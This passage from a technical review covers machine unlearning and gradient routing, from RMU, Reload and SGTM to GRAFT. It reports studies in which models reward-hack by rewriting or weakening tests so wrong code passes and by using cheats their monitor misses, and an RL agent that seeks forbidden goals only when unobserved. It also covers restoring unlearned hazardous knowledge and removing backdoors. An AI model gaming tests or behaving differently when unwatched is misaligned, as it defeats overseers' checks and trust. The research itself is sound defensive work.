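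The knowledge also remained in the models after unlearning. Pal and colleagues used an automated search to find odd strings of text that bring back the right answers when placed before a question. These strings raised accuracy on the biology questions from 30.5 to 52.3 percent for the model that had unlearned from the full set, and from 28.0 to 48.7 percent for the model that had unlearned from the 5 percent subset. Brief fine-tuning on unrelated data also restored some of the knowledge, sometimes faster after unlearning from a small subset.

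### Masked, rewritten and watermarked documents

A forget set can also be incomplete because parts of each document are missing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, altered the documents in three ways. They masked 30 percent of the tokens at random, had the original model paraphrase each document, or had it rewrite each document with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that identifies text as machine-written.

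They used RMU for the WMDP biology questions and NPO to remove the Harry Potter books from a model that had memorised them. All columns are percentages except the last, which measures how easily an outsider can tell that the books were in the training data. Its ideal value is zero.

| Forget text | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Questions about the books | Questions about retained material | Privacy leakage |
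|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Original | 32.3 | 56.9 | 1.2 | 57.2 | −42.1 |
| 30% masked | 33.8 | 56.3 | 0.3 | 55.3 | −49.4 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 50.7 | −53.4 |
| Watermarked (KGW) | 31.3 | 56.9 | 1.0 | 56.9 | −53.5 |
| Watermarked (SynthID) | 32.2 | 56.8 | 1.1 | 56.4 | −48.7 |

On the biology questions, damage to the forget set had little effect on forgetting, but masking more than about 30 percent of the tokens did weaken it, as did a watermark strong enough to degrade the text. With the strongest KGW watermark, the biology score after RMU was 37.6 percent instead of 32.3 percent.

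The results on the books are less reassuring than the paper's summary of them. Unlearning with rewritten text lowered scores on the material the model should have kept by 6.5 points more than unlearning with the original text did. The measure of privacy leakage moved only about a quarter of the way to zero with the original text and barely moved with rewritten text, although Wang and colleagues describe strong suppression. The models stopped answering questions about the books but still showed signs of having trained on them.

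Wang and colleagues then compared which biology questions each model got wrong. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of wrong answers from two models, the overlap is

|E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The models unlearned from each damaged version of the text all had an overlap above 93 percent with the model unlearned from the original. Two models that each got 68 percent of the questions wrong, independently of each other, would overlap by only about 52 percent. The high overlap may mean that the models lost the same knowledge, as Wang and colleagues conclude. It could also arise if unlearning left the models tending to choose the same letter whatever the question. Comparing two runs on the same original text would give a better baseline than chance.

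Wang and colleagues attribute the results to the important words surviving the rewriting. In one example, 94.5 percent of them were preserved. Unlearning from those words alone worked about as well as using the full documents, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the methods respond to deep meaning rather than surface vocabulary. The keyword experiments fit the opposite reading at least as well, since a list of biology terms loses most of the original sentences' meaning. RMU may just teach the model to break down when such terms appear.

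None of these experiments lowers the discovery rate, because every forget document still contributed something. The masking removed words within documents, whereas Pal and colleagues removed whole documents. The rewriting started from the full originals, so it does not show what happens when a developer must generate the text from only a rough description of the subject.

### Working from a stored gradient

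The partially-blind method from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs no forget documents at all. Called Reload, it stores the gradient of the loss over all the training data, one number for each weight, at the end of the original training. It then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient on the remaining data and subtract it from the stored one. Because the total loss is a sum over examples, this gives the gradient of the deleted data: ∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(D ∖ F).
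2. Take a single step of gradient ascent on F.
3. Find the weights that seem most closely fitted to F and give them new starting values.
4. Fine-tune the model on D ∖ F.

To choose which weights to reset, Reload computes for each weight k

(|∇ₖL(F)| + ε) / (|∇ₖL(D)| + ε)

and resets those with the lowest values. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Dampening does the reverse and shrinks the weights for which a similar ratio is highest. Reload's developers reason that a small gradient on F means the weight already fits F well. But the gradient is also small for a weight that has no effect on F, so the score may not find the right weights as precisely as they suggest.

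The method closely matched retraining on ordinary privacy requests. After it deleted a random tenth of CIFAR100, the model's accuracy on the deleted images was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, while with gradient ascent it differed by 18.8 points.

With 100 poisoned CIFAR10 images, Reload achieved high corrected accuracy at every discovery rate, including 10 percent, when 90 poisoned images remained. This is surprising because its last step trains on the retain set with the missed poison still in it, which should make corrective unlearning much harder. The second step has the same weakness. At the end of training ∇L(D) is close to zero, so ∇L(F) is close to −∇L(D ∖ F), and ascent on the deleted data is nearly the same as an ordinary training step on the contaminated retain set. Reload also did better than the methods from the 2024 benchmark in most other tests at low discovery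 rates, including those with swapped labels. Bad Teacher beat it on the CIFAR100 backdoor, but took 68 percent of the time needed for retraining, compared with about 25 percent for Reload.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* also reports that removing the backdoor lowered retained accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR10 and 13 on CIFAR100, regardless of the amount of poison. For swapped labels, the loss was 0.2 to 2.2 points on CIFAR10 and about 5 on CIFAR100. Potion, which the comparison left out, had lost an average of 1.4 points in its own backdoor tests.

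Reload's settings may explain why the backdoor did not return. Reload reset about 40 percent of the CIFAR10 network's weights, then fine-tuned with a learning rate less than a sixth of the original. Such a large reset probably destroys the link between the trigger and the label, and fine-tuning at such a low rate may stop before the model relearns it. Stopping early would then also explain the lost accuracy. Nobody in these experiments tested this explanation by fine-tuning the repaired networks for longer.

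Reload can also fail completely. In one variant, its developers corrected the identified images and put them back into the training data, which should make the repair easier. On the CIFAR100 backdoor, this variant's retained accuracy fell by about 73 points to roughly 1 percent, which is chance level for 100 classes.

#### The version for language models

Storing a gradient for all of a language model's training data is impractical, so this version of Reload starts from questions about the subject to forget. It collects the model's answers, uses another language model to turn them into prompts that draw out more detail, and computes the gradient on the results. It then takes one gradient ascent step, resets part of the model, and fine-tunes on a small sample of other data. The developer must keep a record of which subject to remove, so this version protects privacy less than storing a gradient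 would.

Reload's language-model test used TOFU, which contains biographies of 200 invented authors. For 1 percent of the authors, Reload made Llama-2-7B's answers statistically indistinguishable from those of a model never trained on them, and slightly improved its score on everything else. For 5 and 10 percent, it forgot the authors, but its utility score fell by 0.29 and 0.34, compared with 0.63 for gradient ascent, which wrecks the model. Reload's developers attribute the loss to the size of the repair sample, which was at most 195 examples. They tested low discovery rates only on images, so the results do not show whether the language-model version works when its repair data contains missed documents.

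### Why a small sample can be enough

Results for image classifiers and language models differ partly because the unlearning procedures differ. Retraining learns from the missed examples, whereas RMU and NPO never return to the original training data. They disrupt whatever the forget documents activate in the model, so a few documents can stand for the rest if they are all alike. Potion can likewise remove a shared trigger using a few examples, so success with a small sample is not unique to language models.

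If this explanation is right, RMU should do worse when the protective text contains the missed documents. The best direct evidence comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, which collected protective texts on ordinary biology and computing but found that RMU worked better with text on different subjects. It switched to WikiText "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge", and Wang and colleagues kept WikiText for their biology experiments. However, the rejected texts were supposed to be harmless, so they may have interfered because they resembled the forget documents, not because they contained any of the target knowledge.

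Extending this to a contaminated protective set is an inference, though RMU's formula supports it. A missed document in R would train the model to keep its original activity on text it should forget. But the formula averages over R, so one dangerous document among a thousand harmless ones would contribute only about a thousandth of the protective term, and the forget term might easily outweigh it. Reload's results on images are another reason not to treat contamination as decisive, since the method fine-tuned on missed poison and still corrected the answers.

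The results also depend on what the repair must achieve. On WMDP, a model that writes nonsense gets full credit for forgetting, whereas a repaired image classifier must still recognise a truck when the image has the white corner. SCRUB's success on the two-class PCam scans supports this distinction. But it cannot explain why retraining fails, since retraining with a tenth of the poison identified did not even suppress the backdoor.

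Even with an easier aim, not every method works. On Zephyr-7B, selective synaptic dampening left the hazardous biology score at 55.2 percent and cut MMLU from 58.5 to 41.5. SCRUB reached 45.2 percent on biology with MMLU at 53.7. Knowledge of biology probably involves far more of the network than a trigger does, so dampening has no small group of weights to shrink.

A cleaner test would unlearn from 5 percent of the WMDP documents and mix the other 95 percent into the protective text in varying amounts. Until someone runs it, a developer with a partial list has reason to choose protective text from a source unlikely to contain the target. But text on unrelated subjects does little to protect knowledge close to the target, and ordinary medicine is the knowledge most likely to be lost along with the hazardous biology.

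## Training a model so that unlabelled examples can be removed later

RMU, Potion and the planted-backdoor repairs all start from a finished model, where the unwanted knowledge could be anywhere in the network. With gradient routing, the developer instead steers what the model learns from the labelled examples into one part of the network during training, then deletes that part. This can remove more than leaving the labelled examples out of training would, because the deleted part may also hold much of what the model learned from related examples that nobody labelled.

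### One line of code

For each batch, a training program runs the network forwards to get its outputs, then works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find the gradient for every weight. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. Cloud and colleagues implement it with one extra line of code after a layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's activity, one number per neuron, and `mask` is a list of the same length that the developer supplies for each example. The function `detach()` keeps a value but blocks the gradient through it. In the forward pass, the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask contains, so the output does not change. In the backward pass, only the first term carries a gradient, so each neuron's gradient is multiplied by its mask value. A value of 1 leaves learning unchanged, a value of 0 stops the weights that feed the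 neuron from learning through it, and a negative value pushes them in the opposite direction.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the developer wants virology papers to train only the last two. The mask is (0, 0, 1, 1) for virology papers and (1, 1, 1, 1) for everything else. All four neurons still process every document.

In general, a developer can put a weight α on any connection in the network, separately for each example. If v is some unit and u runs over the units that use its output, then

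routed gradient at v = Σ over u of α(v, u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. Storing a separate weight for every connection and example would take far too much memory, so Cloud and colleagues mask only a few layers and use the same mask for whole groups of examples. This adds negligible computation.

### Expand, route, ablate

To unlearn a capability, Cloud and colleagues use gradient routing in a three-step procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

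1. Expand: add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Route: train the model on all the data. Labelled forget examples update the new neurons, but the original neurons in those layers learn from them more slowly or in reverse. All other examples update everything.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

The missed examples count as ordinary data in the second step, so they train both the original and the new neurons. REM later used a similar sequence on image classifiers that were already trained.

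### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose an effect called absorption to explain why deleting the new neurons could also remove what the missed examples taught. Their hypothesis has three steps:

1. Routing some examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features stay active on related examples without labels, and improve the model's predictions on them.
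3. The smaller errors leave less for the rest of the network to learn, so the same features do not develop elsewhere.

A toy calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from their paper, shows the arithmetic. Let a model's prediction be a + b, where both numbers start at zero and the correct answer is 1. The developer plans to delete a. Each training step raises the numbers it updates in proportion to the remaining error, e = 1 − a − b. A share p of the examples have labels and update only a, while the others update both. On average, then,

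change in a = η × e

change in b = (1 − p) × η × e

so b is always 1 − p times as large as a. Learning stops when a + b = 1, which gives

b = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

With half the examples labelled, b ends at one third, so deleting a leaves the model predicting a third of the correct answer. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled half, training on the other half would have raised the prediction to 1.

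| Share labelled, p | Left after deleting a | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The toy model overstates the effect of deletion. In the first row, with no labels, deletion still removes half the answer because the model has only two parts and they learn equally fast. Only the fall from 0.50 is due to the labels, and the first tenth of them has very little effect. A real network might do better, because absorption could strengthen the features that cause it, as Cloud and colleagues suggest. The order of the examples also matters in the toy model. If all the labelled examples come first, a reaches 1 and b never moves. If they come last, a and b have already settled at one half each, so the labels change nothing.

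### A model that forgets trees

Cloud and colleagues tested the procedure on a language model with 28 million parameters, which they trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The target was every story containing the words "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals. These stories made up a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.

Each word's mask depended on how much more common the word was in tree stories than in other stories. For "tree", the multiplier on the original neurons was −0.75, so they learned in reverse from that word. For "bird", which is about four times as common in tree stories, the multiplier works out at about 0.27, and "toys" trained the original neurons almost normally.

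In the toy model, a multiplier of −0.75 would lower the remainder at p = 0.5 from a third to a ninth. With this multiplier, b falls below zero when more than four-sevenths of the examples have labels, and a has to overshoot to compensate. Cloud and colleagues worried that a similar "tug of war" might occur in the real model, with the original neurons merely learning to make the word "tree" unlikely and the new ones learning to cancel this out. Deleting the new neurons would then suppress a few words without removing any knowledge. Their preliminary measurements were evidence against this. Compared with a model that had never trained on tree stories, the model after deletion did worse on the words in those stories that they had not routed, and better on the words they had.

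They then varied the share of tree stories that were labelled and compared four methods, with at least five training runs for each setting. They measured how much the loss on new tree stories rose, both right after unlearning and after retraining on 64 tree stories. DEMix, the fourth method in the table, gives labelled tree stories a separate module, called an expert, in every layer. The developer later deletes these experts.

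| Method | Labelled tree stories | Missed tree stories | Some labels missing | All labels present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand, Route, Ablate | Train the new neurons | Train the whole model | Forgets most, even after retraining | Resists retraining about as well as RMU |
| Filtering | Left out | Train the whole model | Forgets less | Resists retraining best |
| RMU | Scramble the finished model | Protect its activity | Forgets less | Forgets most, but retraining undoes most of it |
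| DEMix | Train the forget expert | Train the other expert | Gets better at tree stories | Forgets |

Filtering has the same problem as retraining an image classifier. When half the labels are missing, filtering leaves 40,000 tree stories in the training data, which is plenty for a model to learn about trees.

RMU caused the most forgetting when every tree story was labelled, but lost that lead when some labels were missing and the unlabelled tree stories counted as text to protect. This is what one would expect if missed documents in the protective text weaken RMU, though the model was tiny and RMU gave the protective term 200 times the weight of the forget term.

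A control experiment supports routing as the cause. Cloud and colleagues expanded, ablated and fine-tuned a second model in the same way but without masks, and deleting its extra neurons had almost no effect.

The procedure raised the loss on the target stories, but it did not reproduce a model that had never seen them. It also raised the loss on other stories, and routing more data raised that loss further. Given an opening line about a big oak tree, a model trained only on the other stories wrote fluent English and treated the tree as a character: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The routed model's continuation included "So one day it got a yummy." The routed model also wrote broken phrases in a story about a kind girl named Lily, which had nothing to do with trees.

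### Why separate experts fail

DEMix and gradient routing both assign labelled data to a part of the network that the developer can delete. In DEMix, however, only one expert in each layer is active for any given story. When the model trains on an unlabelled tree story, the forget expert is switched off and cannot help reduce the error, so the other expert has to learn about trees from scratch.

In the toy model, labelled examples therefore train only a until it reaches 1, and unlabelled examples train only b until it also reaches 1. The second step of the absorption hypothesis never happens, so deleting a removes nothing from b.

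Deleting the forget expert even made the model better at tree stories whenever any labels were missing. The forget expert had trained only on the labelled tree stories, while the other expert had trained on all the remaining stories, including the unlabelled tree stories, and so had become better at writing in general. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) also found that DEMix performed badly when some topics had much less data than others, because each expert had to learn basic language by itself.

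Roland and colleagues' variant of gradient routing keeps a shared core active at all times. With half the labels missing, it produced a model that was about as good on the forbidden subjects as a normal model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

### Twenty words for virology

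In the story experiment, the labelled examples were a random sample of the target, but Cloud and colleagues also tried labels that covered only a narrow part of it. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus about half of the biology papers that come with WMDP. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

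After training, they deleted those neurons, repaired the model on general text and then retrained it on two of the biology papers. The table shows the loss on text the model had not trained on.

| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining | Lasting increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 | 0.182 |
| Biology papers, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 | 0.171 |
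| General text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 | 0.032 |

A lasting increase of 0.182 in loss means the model gives each correct token in the papers about 17 percent less probability on average, compared with 3 percent less for general text. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens hardly changes the result, so the model lost more than those words. This is the better evidence that a narrow label can make knowledge of a wider subject removable.

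The deletion was crude and damaged performance on general text more than on biology. Biology came out worse only after retraining, and some of that gap may reflect unequal retraining, which used 32 steps on 128 passages each for general text but 20 steps on the same two papers for biology. A later version of the experiment retrained on the original training mixture instead, which was a fairer test. The effect was roughly half as large, with the biology loss ending about 0.1 above its starting value while general text almost recovered. Cloud and colleagues compared the 0.7-billion-parameter model only with its own earlier state, so the experiment does not show how much filtering would have achieved.

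They also routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that a 303-million-parameter model passes from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, and changing it made the model write about California and other states. But language models normally represent US state names in similar ways, so routing "California" there might have produced some of this alignment even without absorption.

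### An agent with few labels

A developer may want to remove a tendency instead of knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which the developer wants it to reach, and a ghost, which the developer wants it to avoid. The developer can tell which one the agent reached only if that square is under oversight. At an oversight level of 10 percent, each square has a one-in-ten chance of being under oversight in each episode.

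The agent's input shows which squares are under oversight, so it can behave differently when the developer cannot check. One obvious training method gives a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other goal. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to ghosts outside oversight whenever they were closer than the diamond.

The routed agent gets the same reward for reaching either goal. It has two experts, and a gate g between 0 and 1 that mixes them:

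activity = g × diamond expert + (1 − g) × ghost expert

When the developer can see which goal the agent reached, only the matching expert learns from the episode, and a separate loss trains the gate to favour that expert. In all other episodes, the experts and the gate all learn. After training, the developer sets g to 1, which switches off the ghost expert.

This agent did about as well at 5 percent oversight as the other methods did at 30 percent, and it achieved something useful even at 1 percent. Discarding the unlabelled episodes worked poorly. Below 40 percent oversight, an agent trained this way never learned to take the shortest route to the diamond, however long it trained, because the remaining episodes were not a random sample of its behaviour.

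An idealised comparison agent trained on a random tenth of all episodes with their true outcomes, data that no real developer could obtain in this setting. It needed three to four times as many steps as the routed agent to reach the same performance, but eventually overtook it. The routed agent almost never headed for the ghost alone but still walked into it on the way to the diamond.

This is weaker evidence for absorption than the stories provide, since the gate is also trained directly on the labels. Both the gate and the routing were necessary. When Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate at one half, the experts specialised early but the difference between them faded. When they used the gate without routing, the experts did not separate reliably.

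The method also works only if the agent behaves sensibly after an expert is deleted. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding a path across the grid, from a disposition, such as heading for the ghost. They expect dispositions to be easier to separate, because two dispositions can share the same capabilities. But after the deletion, the rest of the agent has to handle situations that the deleted expert used to handle. Further training could help, but it might also bring back the unwanted disposition.

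### Reward hacking

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes earn their reward in ways the developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. A model might rewrite a test so that its wrong code passes. A monitor can flag some of these attempts, but penalising the flagged ones may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to choose which parameters each attempt updates. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained model and adds two small sets of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to every layer. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than other behaviour, and the monitor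 would act as a hidden penalty. GRAFT also trains the retain adapter alone on some "anchor" tasks, so that the model still works after the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on an arithmetic puzzle in which it returns both a solution and the test that checks it. The monitor detected only tests rewritten to pass automatically. When these tests were penalised, the model stopped writing them and instead removed a rule from the test in about 26 percent of its attempts. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts, but deleting one adapter reduced the rate to 1.6 percent, compared with 4.7 percent before this training. In a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before. When both adapters were trained on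 all the examples, deleting one left a cheating rate of about 22 percent.

That experiment is a weak test of whether deletion removes the effect of missed examples, because there were few missed examples. The model found the detectable cheat first and kept being rewarded for it, so discovering the others would have earned little extra reward. In a version where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, the simpler method of instructing the model to cheat during training and removing the instruction afterwards did equally well.

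Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model provide a better test, because in some of them the model used undetectable cheats throughout training. In one task, the model answered questions such as "What colour is a banana?" and earned a bonus for including "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor missed "indeed", so a model trained with penalties used that word consistently. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method Ward and colleagues tried, and it did better than penalties even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable cases. But GRAFT's models often did worse at the intended task. The results also depended on which cheats the monitor could detect. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable words in an addition task, the model still cheated about 60 percent of the time after deletion.

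#### A fixed dataset with a fifth of the cheating labelled

In the experiment closest to semi-supervised unlearning, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions involved cheating, and they labelled a random 20 percent of those (the discovery rate). Because the recordings were fixed, the model was trained on the unlabelled cheating even if it would never have found those cheats on its own. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to cheat.

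With the instruction, the GRAFT model did not cheat on any task. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30 percent of tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80 percent. GRAFT therefore reduced cheating more than removing all the target data before training did. Some developers may not want this, because they may want a model that looks for loopholes when asked to. Without the instruction, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run.

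#### Is it absorption?

Ward and colleagues distinguish three ways routing could protect the retain adapter. First, the model may rarely try undetected cheats, as in the arithmetic puzzle. Second, the forget adapter may already make an undetected cheat likely, so training on that cheat changes little. They call this inoculation. Third, training on the cheat may mainly change the forget adapter, which they call absorption.

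Cloud and colleagues' original hypothesis covers the last two. In the toy calculation, every unlabelled example changes a and b equally, and b stays small only because a has already reduced the error, which is what Ward and colleagues call inoculation.

They acknowledge that their evidence for the narrower kind of absorption is weak. GRAFT did better on the programming tasks than training a forget adapter first and then freezing it, which suggests that a fixed inoculation does not explain everything. But in exploratory runs on the toy tasks, gradient sizes did not clearly differ between the two adapters, although earlier work on pretraining had found such a difference. A developer can benefit from routing without knowing the mechanism, but would need to know it to predict when routing will fail.

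### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to routing is that the model may perform worse on the tasks it is meant to retain. An ordinary network can use any neuron for any task, and routing restricts this. Unflagged attempts in GRAFT update both adapters, so some useful skill may end up in the one the developer deletes. Anchor tasks are meant to prevent this. They made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzle, but without them the model's performance fell almost to zero on two of the toy tasks. GRAFT also cannot help when a model cheats in every attempt, because there are no honest solutions to learn from. A penalty does slightly better in that case.

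Some abilities are also hard to separate. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a short code and rebuild the images from it. When they trained it only on the digits 5 to 9, the code worked just as well for rebuilding 0 to 4, so filtering out every example of those digits did not remove the ability. With routing and a penalty on large values in the code, the error on 0 to 4 was four times as high as on the other digits. But filtering with a smaller penalty also achieved much of this separation, so it was not all due to routing. On CIFAR100, routing separated two groups of classes but significantly reduced accuracy.

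Cloud and colleagues also concede that their results are sensitive to settings. A developer must choose which words to route, which layers to expand and how strongly to push the original neurons away. For a large language model, each adjustment could require another pretraining run. The test stories in the story experiment always had correct labels, but a developer with only a partial list of bad examples would have trouble measuring how well the model had forgotten the unlisted ones.

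The comparisons leave out the methods most likely to compete when labels are incomplete. The story experiment includes only one method that edits a finished model, RMU. It omits Potion, as well as a little gradient ascent combined with fine-tuning on the retain set. The control without masks shows that expansion, deletion and brief fine-tuning are not enough alone, but it does not test Potion. Dampening, which Potion refines, did badly on hazardous biology, which gives some reason to expect Potion to struggle with a broad capability. Potion might well succeed on a backdoor, but neither the story experiment nor the GRAFT experiments include a planted trigger.

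Alex Cloud doubts that edits after training can do the same job, partly because the smallest change that makes a model fail a task may be quite different from the smallest change that stops it relearning the task. The story experiment only partly supports this. When every label was present, Expand, Route, Ablate resisted retraining no better than RMU, once Cloud and colleagues had corrected for its general damage to the model. It had an advantage only when labels were missing.

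The method also requires examples to be routed during training, so someone who finds 50 poisoned images in a finished classifier would have to train the model again. GRAFT reduces this work by leaving the pretrained model frozen, but it can then remove only what the model learns in the new round of training. Routing can also be combined with RMU. When every tree story had a label, applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate resisted retraining better than either method alone.

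## Filtering and gradient masking when pretraining labels contain errors

The labels for a pretraining corpus usually come from an automatic classifier, because nobody can read billions of documents. The model learns the dangerous capability from dangerous documents that the classifier misses, and it loses whatever general knowledge was in harmless documents that the classifier flags by mistake.

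*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98 percent of hazardous biology content with a precision of 44 percent. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 22,300 documents, about 12,500 of them harmless, and would miss 200 hazardous ones.

If the corpus grows a hundredfold and the rates stay the same, the classifier misses 20,000 documents. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor is nearly constant across model sizes, and Shilov and colleagues infer from this that larger models will need more accurate filters. However, a model may need more examples to learn a whole field of knowledge than to learn a backdoor.

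Labels for whole documents mark some harmless text as harmful and miss some harmful text, even when the classifier works well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents in a web corpus, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens, so at least 59 percent passed the filter despite containing some medical text.

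A developer can design the training to tolerate such errors or make the filter more precise.

### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, is a form of gradient routing. In every layer, it reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons for the target knowledge. The developer sorts the training text into three groups.

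| Training text | Reserved weights | Ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Active, learn | Active, do not learn |
| Unlabelled | Active, learn | Active, learn |
| Confidently clean | Switched off | Active, learn |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on the confidently clean text prepares the model for this, because the model uses only the ordinary weights on that text.

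Dangerous documents that the labelling misses are supposed to end up in the unlabelled group, where the reserved weights can absorb some of their content. A dangerous document in the confidently clean group should do more damage, because the reserved weights are off and only the ordinary weights can learn its content, as in DEMix. A developer therefore has reason to keep the clean group small and put every doubtful document in the unlabelled group.

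SGTM also masks a different quantity from the one that Cloud and colleagues masked in their experiments. Their mask blocked the gradient on its way back through a layer's neurons. Let a be the activity of those neurons, W the weights that carry it onwards and y = Wa the result. The gradient for W is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) aᵀ

which does not involve the gradient through a. The mask therefore left W free to learn from the target text. It also distorted learning in earlier layers, whose gradients arrive partly through a. SGTM computes every gradient as usual and sets those of the ordinary weights to zero just before the update. It does this in all layers, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked only some.

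The change saves a lot of computation. When Shilov and colleagues used the older version to train a model on Wikipedia, its final losses were about the same as those a model trained on filtered text reached 20 percent of the way through training.

### A bilingual corpus with planted errors

To control the error rate exactly, Shilov and colleagues built a corpus of children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens, more than half of them Spanish, and moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, which also held three-quarters of the English stories. The filtered models trained on everything except the labelled Spanish.

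Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words without erasing much of its knowledge of Spanish. The experimenters therefore trained a small correction for each vocabulary word before measuring the loss, and did the same for the filtered models.

Filtering made the model forget Spanish at least as well as SGTM did when the labels were perfect, but SGTM worked better once the labels missed any Spanish. When they missed 1 percent of it, the SGTM model's loss on Spanish almost equalled that of a model trained on perfectly filtered text, while ordinary filtering had already lost much of its effect. However, SGTM also raised the loss on English somewhat, to about the level the filtered model had reached after 80 percent of its training.

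The experiments also varied the rate of false alarms by labelling some English stories as Spanish. SGTM kept its advantage in forgetting at most combinations of the two error rates, especially when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 percent of the Spanish. It did worse on English than filtering did at most combinations, and the gap was widest when the labels were nearly perfect. SGTM offers little protection against false alarms, because a wrongly flagged English story trains only weights that the developer will delete. None of these runs tested the error that should hurt SGTM most, which is Spanish in the confidently clean group.

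#### How much leaks into the ordinary weights

To measure what the ordinary weights learned from the missed stories, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of normal models on all the English text and increasing amounts of Spanish. They then looked up how much Spanish a normal model needs to match the Spanish loss of the SGTM model after deletion:

leakage = Spanish tokens a normal model needs / Spanish tokens the labels missed

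Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since a filtered model is a normal model trained on whatever the filter missed. When the labels missed 20 percent of the Spanish, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well on Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. A filter would have had to catch 99.87 percent of the 718 million Spanish tokens to limit the model's Spanish as much as SGTM did with 80 percent labelled.

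For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the labels missed up to 40 percent of the Spanish. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved part stayed the same size and so made up a smaller share of the larger models. If the trend continued, SGTM would tolerate more labelling errors in larger models, but the models tested were tiny and covered a narrow range of sizes.

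The leakage figures are probably too low. The experimenters omitted the correction for improbable words from this measurement, so some of the Spanish loss may come from the deletion and not from missing knowledge. Spanish is also an unusually easy target because nearly every sentence can be identified by its vocabulary, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its words with ordinary biology.

To find out why so little leaked, Shilov and colleagues measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights. They used a model trained with perfect labels and applied no masks while measuring. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did. This difference supports the absorption hypothesis, though Ward and colleagues later failed to find it clearly in their adapters. But the ordinary weights received updates of similar size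 from both languages, so size alone can't explain the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

### Biology in Wikipedia

The second experiment used labels from a real classifier, with no errors added deliberately. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and labelled an article as biology if Wikipedia's own topic classifier scored biology highest. These articles contained 3.7 percent of the tokens. Articles on other topics also contain some biology, but nobody knows how much, so the labels' error rate is unknown.

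The experiments compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, where most of the remaining biology is likely to be. Any developer with an imperfect classifier faces this choice, since a strict filter misses less biology but flags much more harmless text.

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, so the experimenters converted each one into computation. If an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with compute C′ instead of the full budget C, then

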